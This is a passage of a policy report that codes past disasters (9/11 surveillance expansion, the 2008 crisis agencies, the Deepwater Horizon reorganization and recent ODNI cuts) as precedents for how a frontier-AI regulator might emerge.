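The Director's office has been in greater danger. President Trump called it "unnecessary and or too big" in June 2026 (Lynch, 2026, *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*). People close to Trump told the Washington Examiner that he would use the acting director, Bill Pulte, to all but eliminate the office (*Inside Trump's plan to tear down ODNI*). Pulte removed about 50 people within days of starting the firings. On July 28 he announced a fifth round and put the total reduction at about 30 percent, which could mean more than 300 jobs (Sakellariadis and Svirnovskiy, 2026, *Pulte boasts about dramatic ODNI cuts*). The Senate confirmed Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, the same day.

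Clayton soon began to undo the cuts, and by November he was asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). In October he became the White House's lead official on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), and in November he took temporary charge of its cyber office (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). These roles give Clayton influence over AI policy, but they do not give the Director's office any legal power over AI companies. They are also personal appointments, so the next Director would not automatically inherit them.

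Trump could not abolish the office by himself, because a statute created it. Pulte's cuts show how much an administration can shrink such a body without asking Congress to repeal the law.

### Coding the case

| Question | September 11 |
|---|---|
| Who held authority before? | The FAA, over the security of airlines and airports |
| Who held it afterward? | The TSA, which moved into the Department of Homeland Security in 2003 |
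| What instrument made the change? | A statute, with a second statute for the move |
| How long did it take? | About five months, counting to February 17, 2002 |
| Does it survive in late 2026? | Yes, inside the department |

The main outcome is coded as a new executive agency, based on the TSA, because the TSA has the most direct power over the airlines whose planes the hijackers used. Using the Department of Homeland Security instead would give the same result, since the president can also remove its secretary at will. The secondary outcomes are the Director of National Intelligence, who has authority over other agencies rather than companies, and the wider surveillance powers that the FBI and the NSA gained.

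Congress created no independent regulator. The Hart-Rudman commission had called its proposed agency "independent", but like the Kemeny commission, it meant only that the agency would be outside the cabinet departments. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress delegated large new powers to the executive after both the attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, and that politics explains the delegation better than legal constraints do.

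The answer to the forecasting question depends on the date. Ninety days after the attacks, the FAA still held authority over airline security, although Congress had named its replacement three weeks earlier. After one year, the TSA, then part of the Transportation Department, held that authority, and the Senate was still debating Bush's bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. After three years, the TSA belonged to the new department, but the law creating the Director of National Intelligence was still three months away.

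## After 9/11: wider surveillance powers for existing agencies

Existing agencies gained power sooner than any of the new bodies did. On October 4, 2001, 23 days after the attacks, President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court approval. Later that month, the Patriot Act widened the FBI's power to demand records from businesses. Both agencies already had the staff and equipment to use their new powers at once.

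### The secret authorization and the Patriot Act

Before the attacks, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governed spying inside the United States. An agency generally had to show a secret court probable cause to believe that each target was a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

Bush's authorization let the NSA conduct surveillance without the court's approval. The agency could intercept a call or email that crossed the border if it believed one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group, even if the other party was an American in the United States. It also collected bulk records of who had called or emailed whom. Bush renewed the authorization about every 45 days, and very few members of Congress knew of it.

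Congress passed the Patriot Act in public, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, and Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks. Like the bill for a homeland security agency, it drew on older proposals, including many provisions the Justice Department had wanted for years.

Section 215 of the act widened the FBI's access to business records. Since 1998, the FBI had been able to ask the surveillance court for records only from hotels, storage facilities, vehicle rental firms and carriers such as airlines. It also needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI seek "any tangible thing" from any business if it was relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

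The act also loosened the rules for national security letters, which are demands for telephone, bank and credit records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. Previously, a senior official, usually at headquarters, had to certify facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. Afterward, the head of any FBI field office could sign a letter, and the records only had to be relevant to a national security investigation.

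### How the secret program became law

In 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that part of the NSA program was unlawful, and several senior officials prepared to resign. Bush changed the program, and the administration began moving it piece by piece under the surveillance court's oversight. In May 2006 the court approved bulk collection of telephone records under section 215. It accepted that nearly all Americans' call records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, on the grounds that the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few useful ones. The public learned of this interpretation only in 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

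The New York Times revealed the program's interception of calls and emails in December 2005. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved a version of it in January 2007, but a second judge soon interpreted the law more narrowly, and the administration told Congress that it was losing intelligence. Congress then authorized the interception, first through a temporary law in August 2007 and then through the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008.

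Section 702 of the 2008 act ended the need for a separate court order for each foreign target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence describe the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting and searching it, and the court approves both for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets, who must be foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad, and compel American companies to hand over the targets' communications. A company that defies a court order to comply can be held in contempt.

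The new law was stricter than Bush's authorization because it required court review and barred the NSA from targeting anyone inside the country. But its purpose was broader, covering foreign intelligence in general. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation. Disclosure of the program had led Congress to regulate it but keep most of it.

The main retreat came with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Before it, the NSA held the country's call records and searched them itself. Afterward, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to get those within two steps of a specific target. The agency still received 534 million call records in 2017 from orders covering 40 targets. It later found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. The NSA suspended the program in 2019, ODNI notes, and the authority expired the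 following year.

### Use and misuse

The official figures show that use of these powers rose and fell separately.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in national security letters | About 8,500 in 2000 and 56,500 in 2004 | Between 29,203 and 37,267 a year from 2023 to 2025 |
| Estimated section 702 targets | About 89,000 in 2013 | 349,823 in 2025 |
| FBI search terms for Americans in section 702 data | 119,383 in 2022 | 7,413 in 2025 |

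In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general examined the FBI's use of national security letters, which agents could issue without a judge's approval. In a sample of 77 case files, 17 contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. FBI staff had also sent telephone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and often promised a subpoena that nobody had requested. The inspector general did not find criminal misconduct, but the FBI had not kept track of how agents used their power.

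A similar problem arose under section 702. When a foreign target writes to an American, the government collects the American's message too, and the FBI can later search for it using the American's name or email address. *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports that FBI staff ran more than 278,000 improper searches in the early 2020s. They looked for racial justice protesters, people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and donors to a congressional campaign. The surveillance court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

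The number of searches then fell sharply. ODNI attributes the drop to tighter controls and more cautious staff after Congress wrote the FBI's reforms into law in 2024. In testimony to Congress for the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, Goitein (2026) countered that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

### The arguments over section 702

Supporters argue that the old rule had become absurd. Much of the world's email passes through American companies, so the government needed a judge's permission to read messages between two foreigners overseas. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Support also crosses party lines, with 147 House Democrats voting for the 2024 renewal (Himes, *One Page Fact Sheet on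 FISA Section 702*).

Civil-liberties groups object mainly to how Section 702 surveillance handles Americans' messages. *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026) welcomed Section 702's lapse because the program routinely collects Americans' emails, messages and calls without a warrant. Goitein adds that the 2024 law greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

Congress is debating a warrant rule that would apply only when an agency searches the data for information about an American, so the value of spying on foreigners does not settle the dispute. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax agency. It notes that the surveillance court has agreed four times. But in a ruling released in January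 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that such searches generally do require a warrant.

The FBI's estimates support both sides of the debate over requiring a warrant. In 2025, 786 of its search terms were mainly meant to protect the American being searched for, such as a possible target of hackers. Showing probable cause would often be impossible in those cases. But 3,934 were for people who were already targets or subjects of an FBI investigation, where a warrant would be more practical.

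The evidence for the bulk programs is much weaker. Inspectors general from five agencies reported in 2009 that most intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name cases in which Bush's secret program had directly contributed to a counterterrorism success. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the telephone records program had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation the Board reviewed, but later that year it judged surveillance under section 702 valuable.

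### Expiry dates and the lapse of 2026

Congress gave section 215 and section 702 expiry dates so that it would have to reconsider them. For years it renewed section 215 while most members knew little or nothing of the bulk collection. The expiry date gave members leverage only after Snowden's leak. Section 215 lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day.

Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and this time Congress did not revive it. The FBI went back to the narrower 1998 rules, except for investigations that began, or offenses that occurred, before the expiration. The exception matters because ODNI reports 17 business records orders from 2023 to 2025 and has identified none under the narrower rules. Three orders in 2025 produced records containing an estimated 268,369 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

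Congress renewed section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, the last time for only two years. In April 2026 House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal and settled for a ten-day extension, according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026). A second extension lasted until June 12. Early that month, seven Senate Republicans joined Democrats to block a longer extension, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess.

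Section 702 therefore lapsed for the first time since 2008. Privacy concerns were not the only cause. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how the deadline coincided with a fight over the acting intelligence director.

Collection continued after the lapse because the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The Congressional Research Service says companies must still comply and the court can still enforce the orders. Once the approval runs out, the government will generally need a separate order for each target again. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging him to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorize the surveillance.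 Such an order would return the program to roughly the legal footing it had in 2001.

In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore FISA Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) uses the Brennan Center's calculation that the current approval ends on March 17, 2027. Some lawmakers hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress had used for a short extension in 2023. More than 25 civil society groups opposed that plan, and negotiators had not reached a decision by November 18.

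The expiry dates forced votes and some reforms, but they worked slowly, and only when members of Congress knew how the agencies were using the law.

### The Board and the court's outside lawyers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began as a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. Congress created it inside the White House in 2004 and made it an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members in 2007. The Board can read classified files and publish its findings, but it cannot order an agency to stop anything.

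The USA FREEDOM Act added a second safeguard. Until then, the surveillance court normally heard only from the government. The act requires the court to appoint an outside lawyer, known as an amicus, in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the judges find this inappropriate. An amicus could have challenged the 2006 interpretation of section 215 before it took effect.

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Board's Democratic members, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. The Record reported that the Board, which needs three members for a quorum, could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue approved work. The FBI also closed an internal office that looked for surveillance misuse, according to a New York Times report cited in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

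The judge's ruling in May 2025 restored two of the dismissed members, but an appeals court suspended it on July 1 and later postponed the case to await the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That decision may not settle the matter, because the Board advises and investigates but, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, has no binding powers over private parties. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the court to side with the Board's former members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

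The dismissals also left the Board with no member to argue that a court should approve the FBI's searches for Americans. The Board's Democratic majority had recommended this in 2023, and Williams had dissented. A 2026 staff report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, calls section 702 one of the country's most valuable tools and concludes that recent reforms have helped privacy. Williams also urged Congress to renew the law. The staff still criticize the FBI, and found that its process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor.

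### Coding the outcome

| Question | Surveillance after September 11 |
|---|---|
| Who held authority before? | The FBI and the NSA, under the 1978 law and its court |
| Who held it afterward? | The same agencies, with wider powers |
| What instrument made the change? | A secret presidential authorization, then statutes |
| How long did it take? | 23 days for the NSA and 45 days for the FBI |
| Does it survive in late 2026? | Partly: the letters continue, section 215 covers only older cases, and section 702 has lapsed but collection continues |

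After 9/11, the FBI and the NSA gained power to demand data from companies, but not to decide how an airline should operate. Their wider powers are therefore coded as a secondary outcome, in the category "empowered existing agency", and the new agency for airline security is the main outcome. By the same rule, an agency that gained only access to AI companies' data after an incident would not count as the regulator of frontier AI.

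The FBI and the NSA held their new powers at all three forecast dates, but anyone checking a forecast then would have found only the Patriot Act, because the NSA's program stayed secret for more than four years. A forecast that relies on public records can miss such a change, especially if an intelligence agency is among the candidates.

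## After the 2008 financial crisis: new oversight bodies and a stronger Federal Reserve

Congress created two independent regulators during and after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Neither Three Mile Island nor the September 11 attacks had led it to create one. In response to the 2008 crisis, Congress also gave more power to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, although many members blamed the Fed for failing to prevent the crisis.

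Lenders had made millions of home loans that borrowers could not repay once house prices fell, and banks around the world held investments built from those loans. The panic became acute when the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The next day, the Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The crisis built up over more than a year, so any starting date is partly arbitrary. The coding counts from Lehman's failure because it comes closest to the sudden, widely known event that the forecast requires.

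| Statute | New body | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and Economic Recovery Act, July 30, 2008 | FHFA | Regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, October 3, 2008 | Special Inspector General and Congressional Oversight Panel | Monitored the $700 billion bailout |
| Dodd-Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | Financial Stability Oversight Council | Looks for risks to the whole financial system |
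| Dodd-Frank Act | Office of Financial Research, in the Treasury | Collects data for the Council |
| Dodd-Frank Act | CFPB | Writes and enforces rules on consumer loans |

### What the new bodies replaced

Before the crisis, a small office in the housing department supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders. The office depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies lobbied Congress heavily. The July 2008 act abolished that office and a separate board that oversaw regional home loan banks, and gave both jobs to the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The new agency had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, and the institutions it regulated paid its costs. On September 6, the FHFA took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

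That was nine days before Lehman failed. This report dates the crisis from Lehman's failure, so it does not count the FHFA as a product of the disaster, just as it does not count the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a product of Three Mile Island. A forecaster who dated the crisis from August 2007, when credit markets first seized up, would include the FHFA.

The two bailout watchdogs were temporary and had no power to regulate banks. The inspector general investigated fraud, while the panel, chaired by Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, held hearings and published reports.

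The Dodd-Frank Act also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had supervised savings institutions, including the failed lenders Washington Mutual and IndyMac, as well as AIG's parent company. The office collected its fees from the institutions it regulated, and lenders could switch regulators by changing their charter, so it had a reason to be lenient. Three older bank regulators, including the Fed, divided its work in July 2011.

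### Warren's commission and the Treasury's plan

The idea for the CFPB came from Warren's *Unsafe at Any Rate*, a 2007 essay published before most of the damage was visible. It argued that a company could not sell a toaster with a one-in-five chance of catching fire but could sell a mortgage with the same chance of ending in foreclosure. Bank regulators cared mainly about keeping banks solvent, and many lenders were not banks. In 2005, companies with no federal supervision made 52 percent of subprime mortgages, the loans for borrowers with weak credit.

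Warren proposed a Financial Product Safety Commission, modeled on the agency that regulates the safety of household goods. It would collect data on loans, review their safety and order changes to dangerous ones before lenders could sell them. Warren was also open to giving this work to an existing agency, provided that a single agency was responsible for it.

Members of both chambers introduced bills for such a commission in March 2009, according to the Tobin Project's *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (2009), which collected responses from five experts. Katherine Porter, a law professor, supported a new agency but thought Warren had chosen the wrong model, because the household goods agency does not test products before sale. She preferred something like the Food and Drug Administration, with trials of new loans on real borrowers. Tamara Draut, of the think tank Demos,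 argued that Warren's commission would have prevented the collapse altogether. But the Fed had held the power to ban abusive mortgage terms since 1994 and issued broad rules only in July 2008, so a regulator with the right powers might still not have used them.

On June 17, 2009, the Obama administration released an 88-page plan for the whole financial system, which Jones Day's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009) described as dramatically increasing the federal government's role. The plan included a Consumer Financial Protection Agency under a five-member board, and the administration sent Congress a bill for the agency on June 30. The U.S. Treasury's *Administration's Regulatory Reform Agenda Moves Forward* (2009) reported that congressional leaders were committed to passing reform by the end of the year, but they missed that target by almost seven months.

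A forecaster who relies on labels could easily misclassify a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009) called the proposed Consumer Financial Protection Agency a "new executive agency", while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Consumer Financial Protection Agency* (2009) called it independent. Both were right, because the term "executive agency" in federal law includes independent bodies. A bill's clauses on appointment and dismissal are a better guide to an agency's independence.

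### How the agency ended up inside the Fed

The House passed a bill to create a standalone consumer agency in December 2009. Getting one through the Senate was harder. Banks and most Republicans argued that a regulator focused only on consumers might weaken the banks, and that the officials responsible for the banks' soundness should remain in charge of protecting consumers. Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, needed 60 votes and negotiated with Bob Corker, a Republican from Tennessee. In early 2010 they discussed putting the consumer regulator inside the Fed.

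Many of the consumer agency's supporters were appalled by the plan to put it inside the Fed, which had neglected the same work for years. Warren said her first choice was a strong agency and her second was no agency. The final version met most of their objections. The CFPB is legally a bureau of the Fed, but the Fed cannot intervene in its cases, block its rules or choose its staff. Corker voted against the Dodd-Frank Act anyway. The Senate passed it 60 to 39, with three Republicans in favor.

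The Bureau's unusual protections came out of this bargaining.

Dodd's bill put a single director in charge of the Bureau. Warren had proposed a commission and the Treasury a board, but the Bureau's supporters came to prefer one person, who could build an agency quickly and could not be outvoted. Opponents wanted a group whose members from each party could restrain the others. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators refused to confirm anyone as director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the Bureau's budget. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, and the Senate confirmed him 18 months later.

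The Bureau's director, like the FHFA's, had a five-year term and could not be dismissed at will. The Bureau's supporters wanted these protections in case a president hostile to it took office.

The Bureau got its money from the Fed, which earns its own income and needs no annual budget from Congress. The director could request whatever was reasonably necessary, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Dodd's committee defended this arrangement by citing the old regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which Congress had been able to pressure by controlling its budget. Moving the Bureau into the Fed was a concession to opponents, but it also made it easier to give the Bureau's allies the funding they wanted.

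Industry won limits on the Bureau's authority. Banks with assets of $10 billion or less kept their existing examiners, and most car dealers were exempt. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can also veto a Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if the rule would endanger the banking or financial system.

### Why the Fed gained power after failing

The Fed was among the agencies most at fault in the crisis. It supervised several of the largest banks that needed rescuing, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later blamed it for failing to stem the flow of bad mortgages. Senator Dodd's first draft of the reform bill, in November 2009, would have moved nearly all of the Fed's bank supervision to a new agency.

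The Treasury, by contrast, proposed in its June 2009 plan that the Fed supervise every financial firm large enough to endanger the economy, whether or not the firm owned a bank. The Treasury's reasons were mostly practical. The Fed already supervised the biggest banking groups, which since September 2008 had included the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. It would also have to lend in a panic, and it could lend more sensibly if it already knew the borrowers. A new agency would have needed years to hire people with the same knowledge.

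The Fed also had support outside Washington. Its 12 regional banks campaigned against Dodd's plan to let it supervise only the largest banks, as did small local banks that liked their Fed examiners. In May 2010 the Senate voted 91 to 8 to let the Fed keep supervising the smaller banks.

Congress did penalize the Fed for its mistakes. It moved the Fed's consumer protection work to the CFPB. The Fed could no longer rescue a single company as it had rescued AIG, because emergency loans now had to go through programs open to many borrowers. Those loans also needed the Treasury secretary's approval. The Treasury had wanted the Fed to choose which non-bank firms to supervise, but Congress gave that choice to the Council.

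Blame for the crisis did not disqualify the Federal Reserve, which had staff, knowledge and a tool that no other agency had. But Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had little that another bank regulator could not supply.

### How the Council designates a company

The Council has ten voting members. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of the others lead financial regulators. It can place a non-bank company under Fed supervision if serious financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability, or if the company's size, connections or mix of activities could do so even if the company is healthy. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out both grounds.

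Under the guidance in force since 2023, designation works like this:

1. The Council picks a company for a preliminary evaluation, using mainly public information and data that regulators already hold.
2. If the company still looks dangerous, the members vote to begin an in-depth evaluation and ask it for detailed information.
3. The members vote on a proposed designation. It needs two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury secretary.
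4. The company may demand a hearing.
5. A final vote, with the same majority, puts the company under the Fed, which sets standards for matters such as its capital.
6. The company may sue, and the Council must reconsider the designation at least once a year.

The president can dismiss the Treasury secretary at will, so no company can come under the Fed this way without the administration's consent.

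The Council has designated four companies on these grounds, and none remains under the Fed.

| Company | Designated | Released | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it sold most of its business |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

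MetLife was the only designated company to sue. A federal judge found that the Council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress, and that it had wrongly ignored what designation would cost the company. The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal in January 2018.

In 2019 the Council wrote both of the judge's points into its guidance. It also promised to deal with risky activities across the industry first and to designate a company only if that failed. Janet Yellen, President Biden's Treasury secretary, complained that designating a company under those rules could take six years, and the Council removed these requirements in 2023. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring them (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concluded that the proposal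 would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

Companies reasonably complain that designating one insurer raises its costs while its rivals carry on with the same business. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade group, welcomed the proposal as more transparent and tailored in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). But an approach based on activities works only if some regulator has power over the activity and is willing to use it. In 2008, no regulator had the power or the will to control the trades that ruined AIG.

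The Financial Stability Oversight Council has not used its disputed power to designate nonbank financial companies in over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, found that the Council's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, though it was supposed to meet every quarter. The Council explained that it had not selected any company to consider. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the committee's charter. In July 2026 the Council was still working on the final guidance, according to the U.S. Treasury.

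### The CFPB since 2020

The Supreme Court removed the director's job protection first. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled 5–4 that Congress could not give so much power to one person whom the president could not freely dismiss. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that a president might serve a whole term without appointing a director. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that presidents can control a single director more easily than a commission. The Court left the rest of the Bureau intact and a year later applied the same rule to the FHFA.

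In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Bureau's funding, ruling seven to two that Congress may let an agency draw money from outside the annual budget. In the July 2025 budget law, Congress cut the limit on that funding almost in half, from 12 percent to 6.5 percent.

By that time the Bureau had mostly stopped working. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed its director and put his budget director, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told the staff to stop nearly all their work and told the Fed that the Bureau needed no more money for the time being. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes the Bureau as largely inoperable since then and reports that much of its recent activity has been undoing its earlier work.

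The Bureau's designers had protected it from Congress and from a hostile president, but not from its own director. Once the president could freely replace the director, a single dismissal was enough to take over the agency, whereas taking over a commission would have required several. The director also decides how much money to request, so although Congress could not easily cut the Bureau's funding, a director could cut it off by requesting none.

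Courts have been the main obstacle to closing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In March 2025 a judge blocked the administration's plan to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff. A year later the government proposed a smaller cut. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put the cut at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* put it at around half of the remaining employees. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the cuts begin immediately. According to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026), the Bureau and its union then agreed to freeze the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, and a judge approved the agreement.

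The administration also tried to halt the Bureau's funding. The law lets the Fed pay the Bureau only out of the Fed's "combined earnings", and government lawyers argued in late 2025 that the Fed had none because it was running at a loss. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful and unconstitutional in September 2026, and that two other judges have reached similar decisions.

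Trump's nominee for director is Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the Bureau's deputy director in Trump's first term. Johnson told senators he had an "open mind" about how many people the Bureau needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*). The banking committee approved him 13 to 11, with Democrats objecting that he was too close to the industry (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging the full Senate to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026).

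The Fed has fared better. Its leaders still have removal protection because of the exception the Supreme Court made in June 2026. But it has lost some of what it gained. It supervises no designated companies, and in 2018 Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the stricter standards that Dodd-Frank had required the Fed to set.

### Coding the case

| Question | The 2008 financial crisis |
|---|---|
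| Who held authority before? | The Fed, which wrote the main federal rules on mortgage lending, and several bank regulators that enforced them |
| Who held it afterward? | The CFPB |
| What instrument made the change? | A statute |
| How long did it take? | 34 months, counting from Lehman's failure to July 21, 2011 |
| Does it survive in late 2026? | Yes, but without removal protection and with much of its work stopped |

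The main outcome is coded as a new independent regulator, the CFPB, because it has the most direct power over the loans that caused the crisis and Congress originally protected its director from removal. This coding is less certain than the other two, because someone who sees the collapse of giant firms as the real hazard would focus on the Fed and code the case as an empowered existing agency. Here the Fed's gains are a secondary outcome, as is the Council, which counts as a new executive agency because the president can remove its chair at will.

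The existing regulators still held authority over mortgage lenders 90 days after Lehman failed, and also a year after, when the Treasury's bill was before Congress. Three years after the failure, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had been able to write mortgage rules for only eight weeks. It still had no director, and without one it could not use its new power to supervise nonbank lenders.

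## Deepwater Horizon: an agency divided by order and reunited by order

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took almost three years to gain its powers, partly because Congress had to create it. Within a month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the interior secretary ordered the breakup of the offshore drilling agency without waiting for Congress. In 2026 another secretary used the same kind of order to undo most of the breakup.

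The rig exploded on April 20, 2010, as its crew finished drilling an exploratory well for BP about 50 miles off Louisiana. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico before engineers controlled the well three months later.

### One agency with three jobs

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed the government, and enforced safety rules on their offshore rigs. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 percent of the department's revenue, according to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010).

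Federal law called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil, but also for protecting workers and the environment. The two aims often conflicted, because a longer review of a drilling plan delays income for the company and the Treasury. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the disaster. It found that politicians and companies had often pushed the MMS to put development first.

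Under several presidents, the MMS tried to require each company to keep a documented system for managing safety risks, including those its contractors created. The industry objected, and the MMS adopted the rule only after the blowout. The agency also wanted companies to report more data on accidents, but gave up when the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. As a result, companies had no legal duty to report near misses.

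The agency had weaknesses besides its conflict of interest. Over two decades, its budget for leasing and safety shrank or stayed flat while deepwater production boomed. It also lacked engineers who understood the newest drilling technology. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar told senators that 62 inspectors covered the whole outer continental shelf, as Snow reported in *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring* (2010). Dividing the agency would not by itself provide more or better inspectors.

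The companies made the decisions that led to the blowout. The commission listed nine choices that raised the risk at the well, and at least seven of them saved time. The MMS had approved one of the nine, BP's plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

Congress passed a statute that ended a similar conflict at the Atomic Energy Commission years before Three Mile Island. Offshore drilling got a separate safety regulator only after Deepwater Horizon, and without a statute.

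### The split came before the investigation

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 19, 2010 | Salazar orders the division of the MMS into three bodies |
| May 22, 2010 | Obama announces the investigative commission |
| June 18, 2010 | Salazar renames the MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement |
| October 1, 2010 | The Office of Natural Resources Revenue becomes a separate office |
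| January 11, 2011 | The commission publishes its report |
| October 1, 2011 | Two new bureaus replace the interim bureau |

One of the two new bureaus, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), leased the seabed and reviewed the environmental effects of drilling. The other, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued drilling permits, inspected rigs and fined companies.

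Salazar signed his order to split the agency three days before Obama announced the commission and almost eight months before it reported. The commission later supported the separation and asked for a stronger version of it. Some accounts, including the environmental group NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, wrongly attribute the two bureaus to the commission's recommendation. A forecaster who makes the same mistake would overestimate investigators' influence and underestimate how soon reorganization can come.

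Salazar could act quickly because no statute had created the MMS. In the Department of the Interior's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010), he reminded the agency's 1,700 employees that a secretarial order had created it in 1982. His own order relied on a 1950 reorganization plan that lets the secretary move work around the department.

The interim bureau was mostly the old agency under a new name, but it had a new director, Michael Bromwich. The head of the MMS had resigned under public pressure in May 2010 (Associated Press, 2026). The interim bureau issued tougher rules that autumn, a year before BSEE opened. One rule required an engineer to certify that a well's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, met new standards (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS*, 2011). The Department of the Interior had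 also used its existing powers to halt deepwater drilling.

### The safety agency the commission wanted

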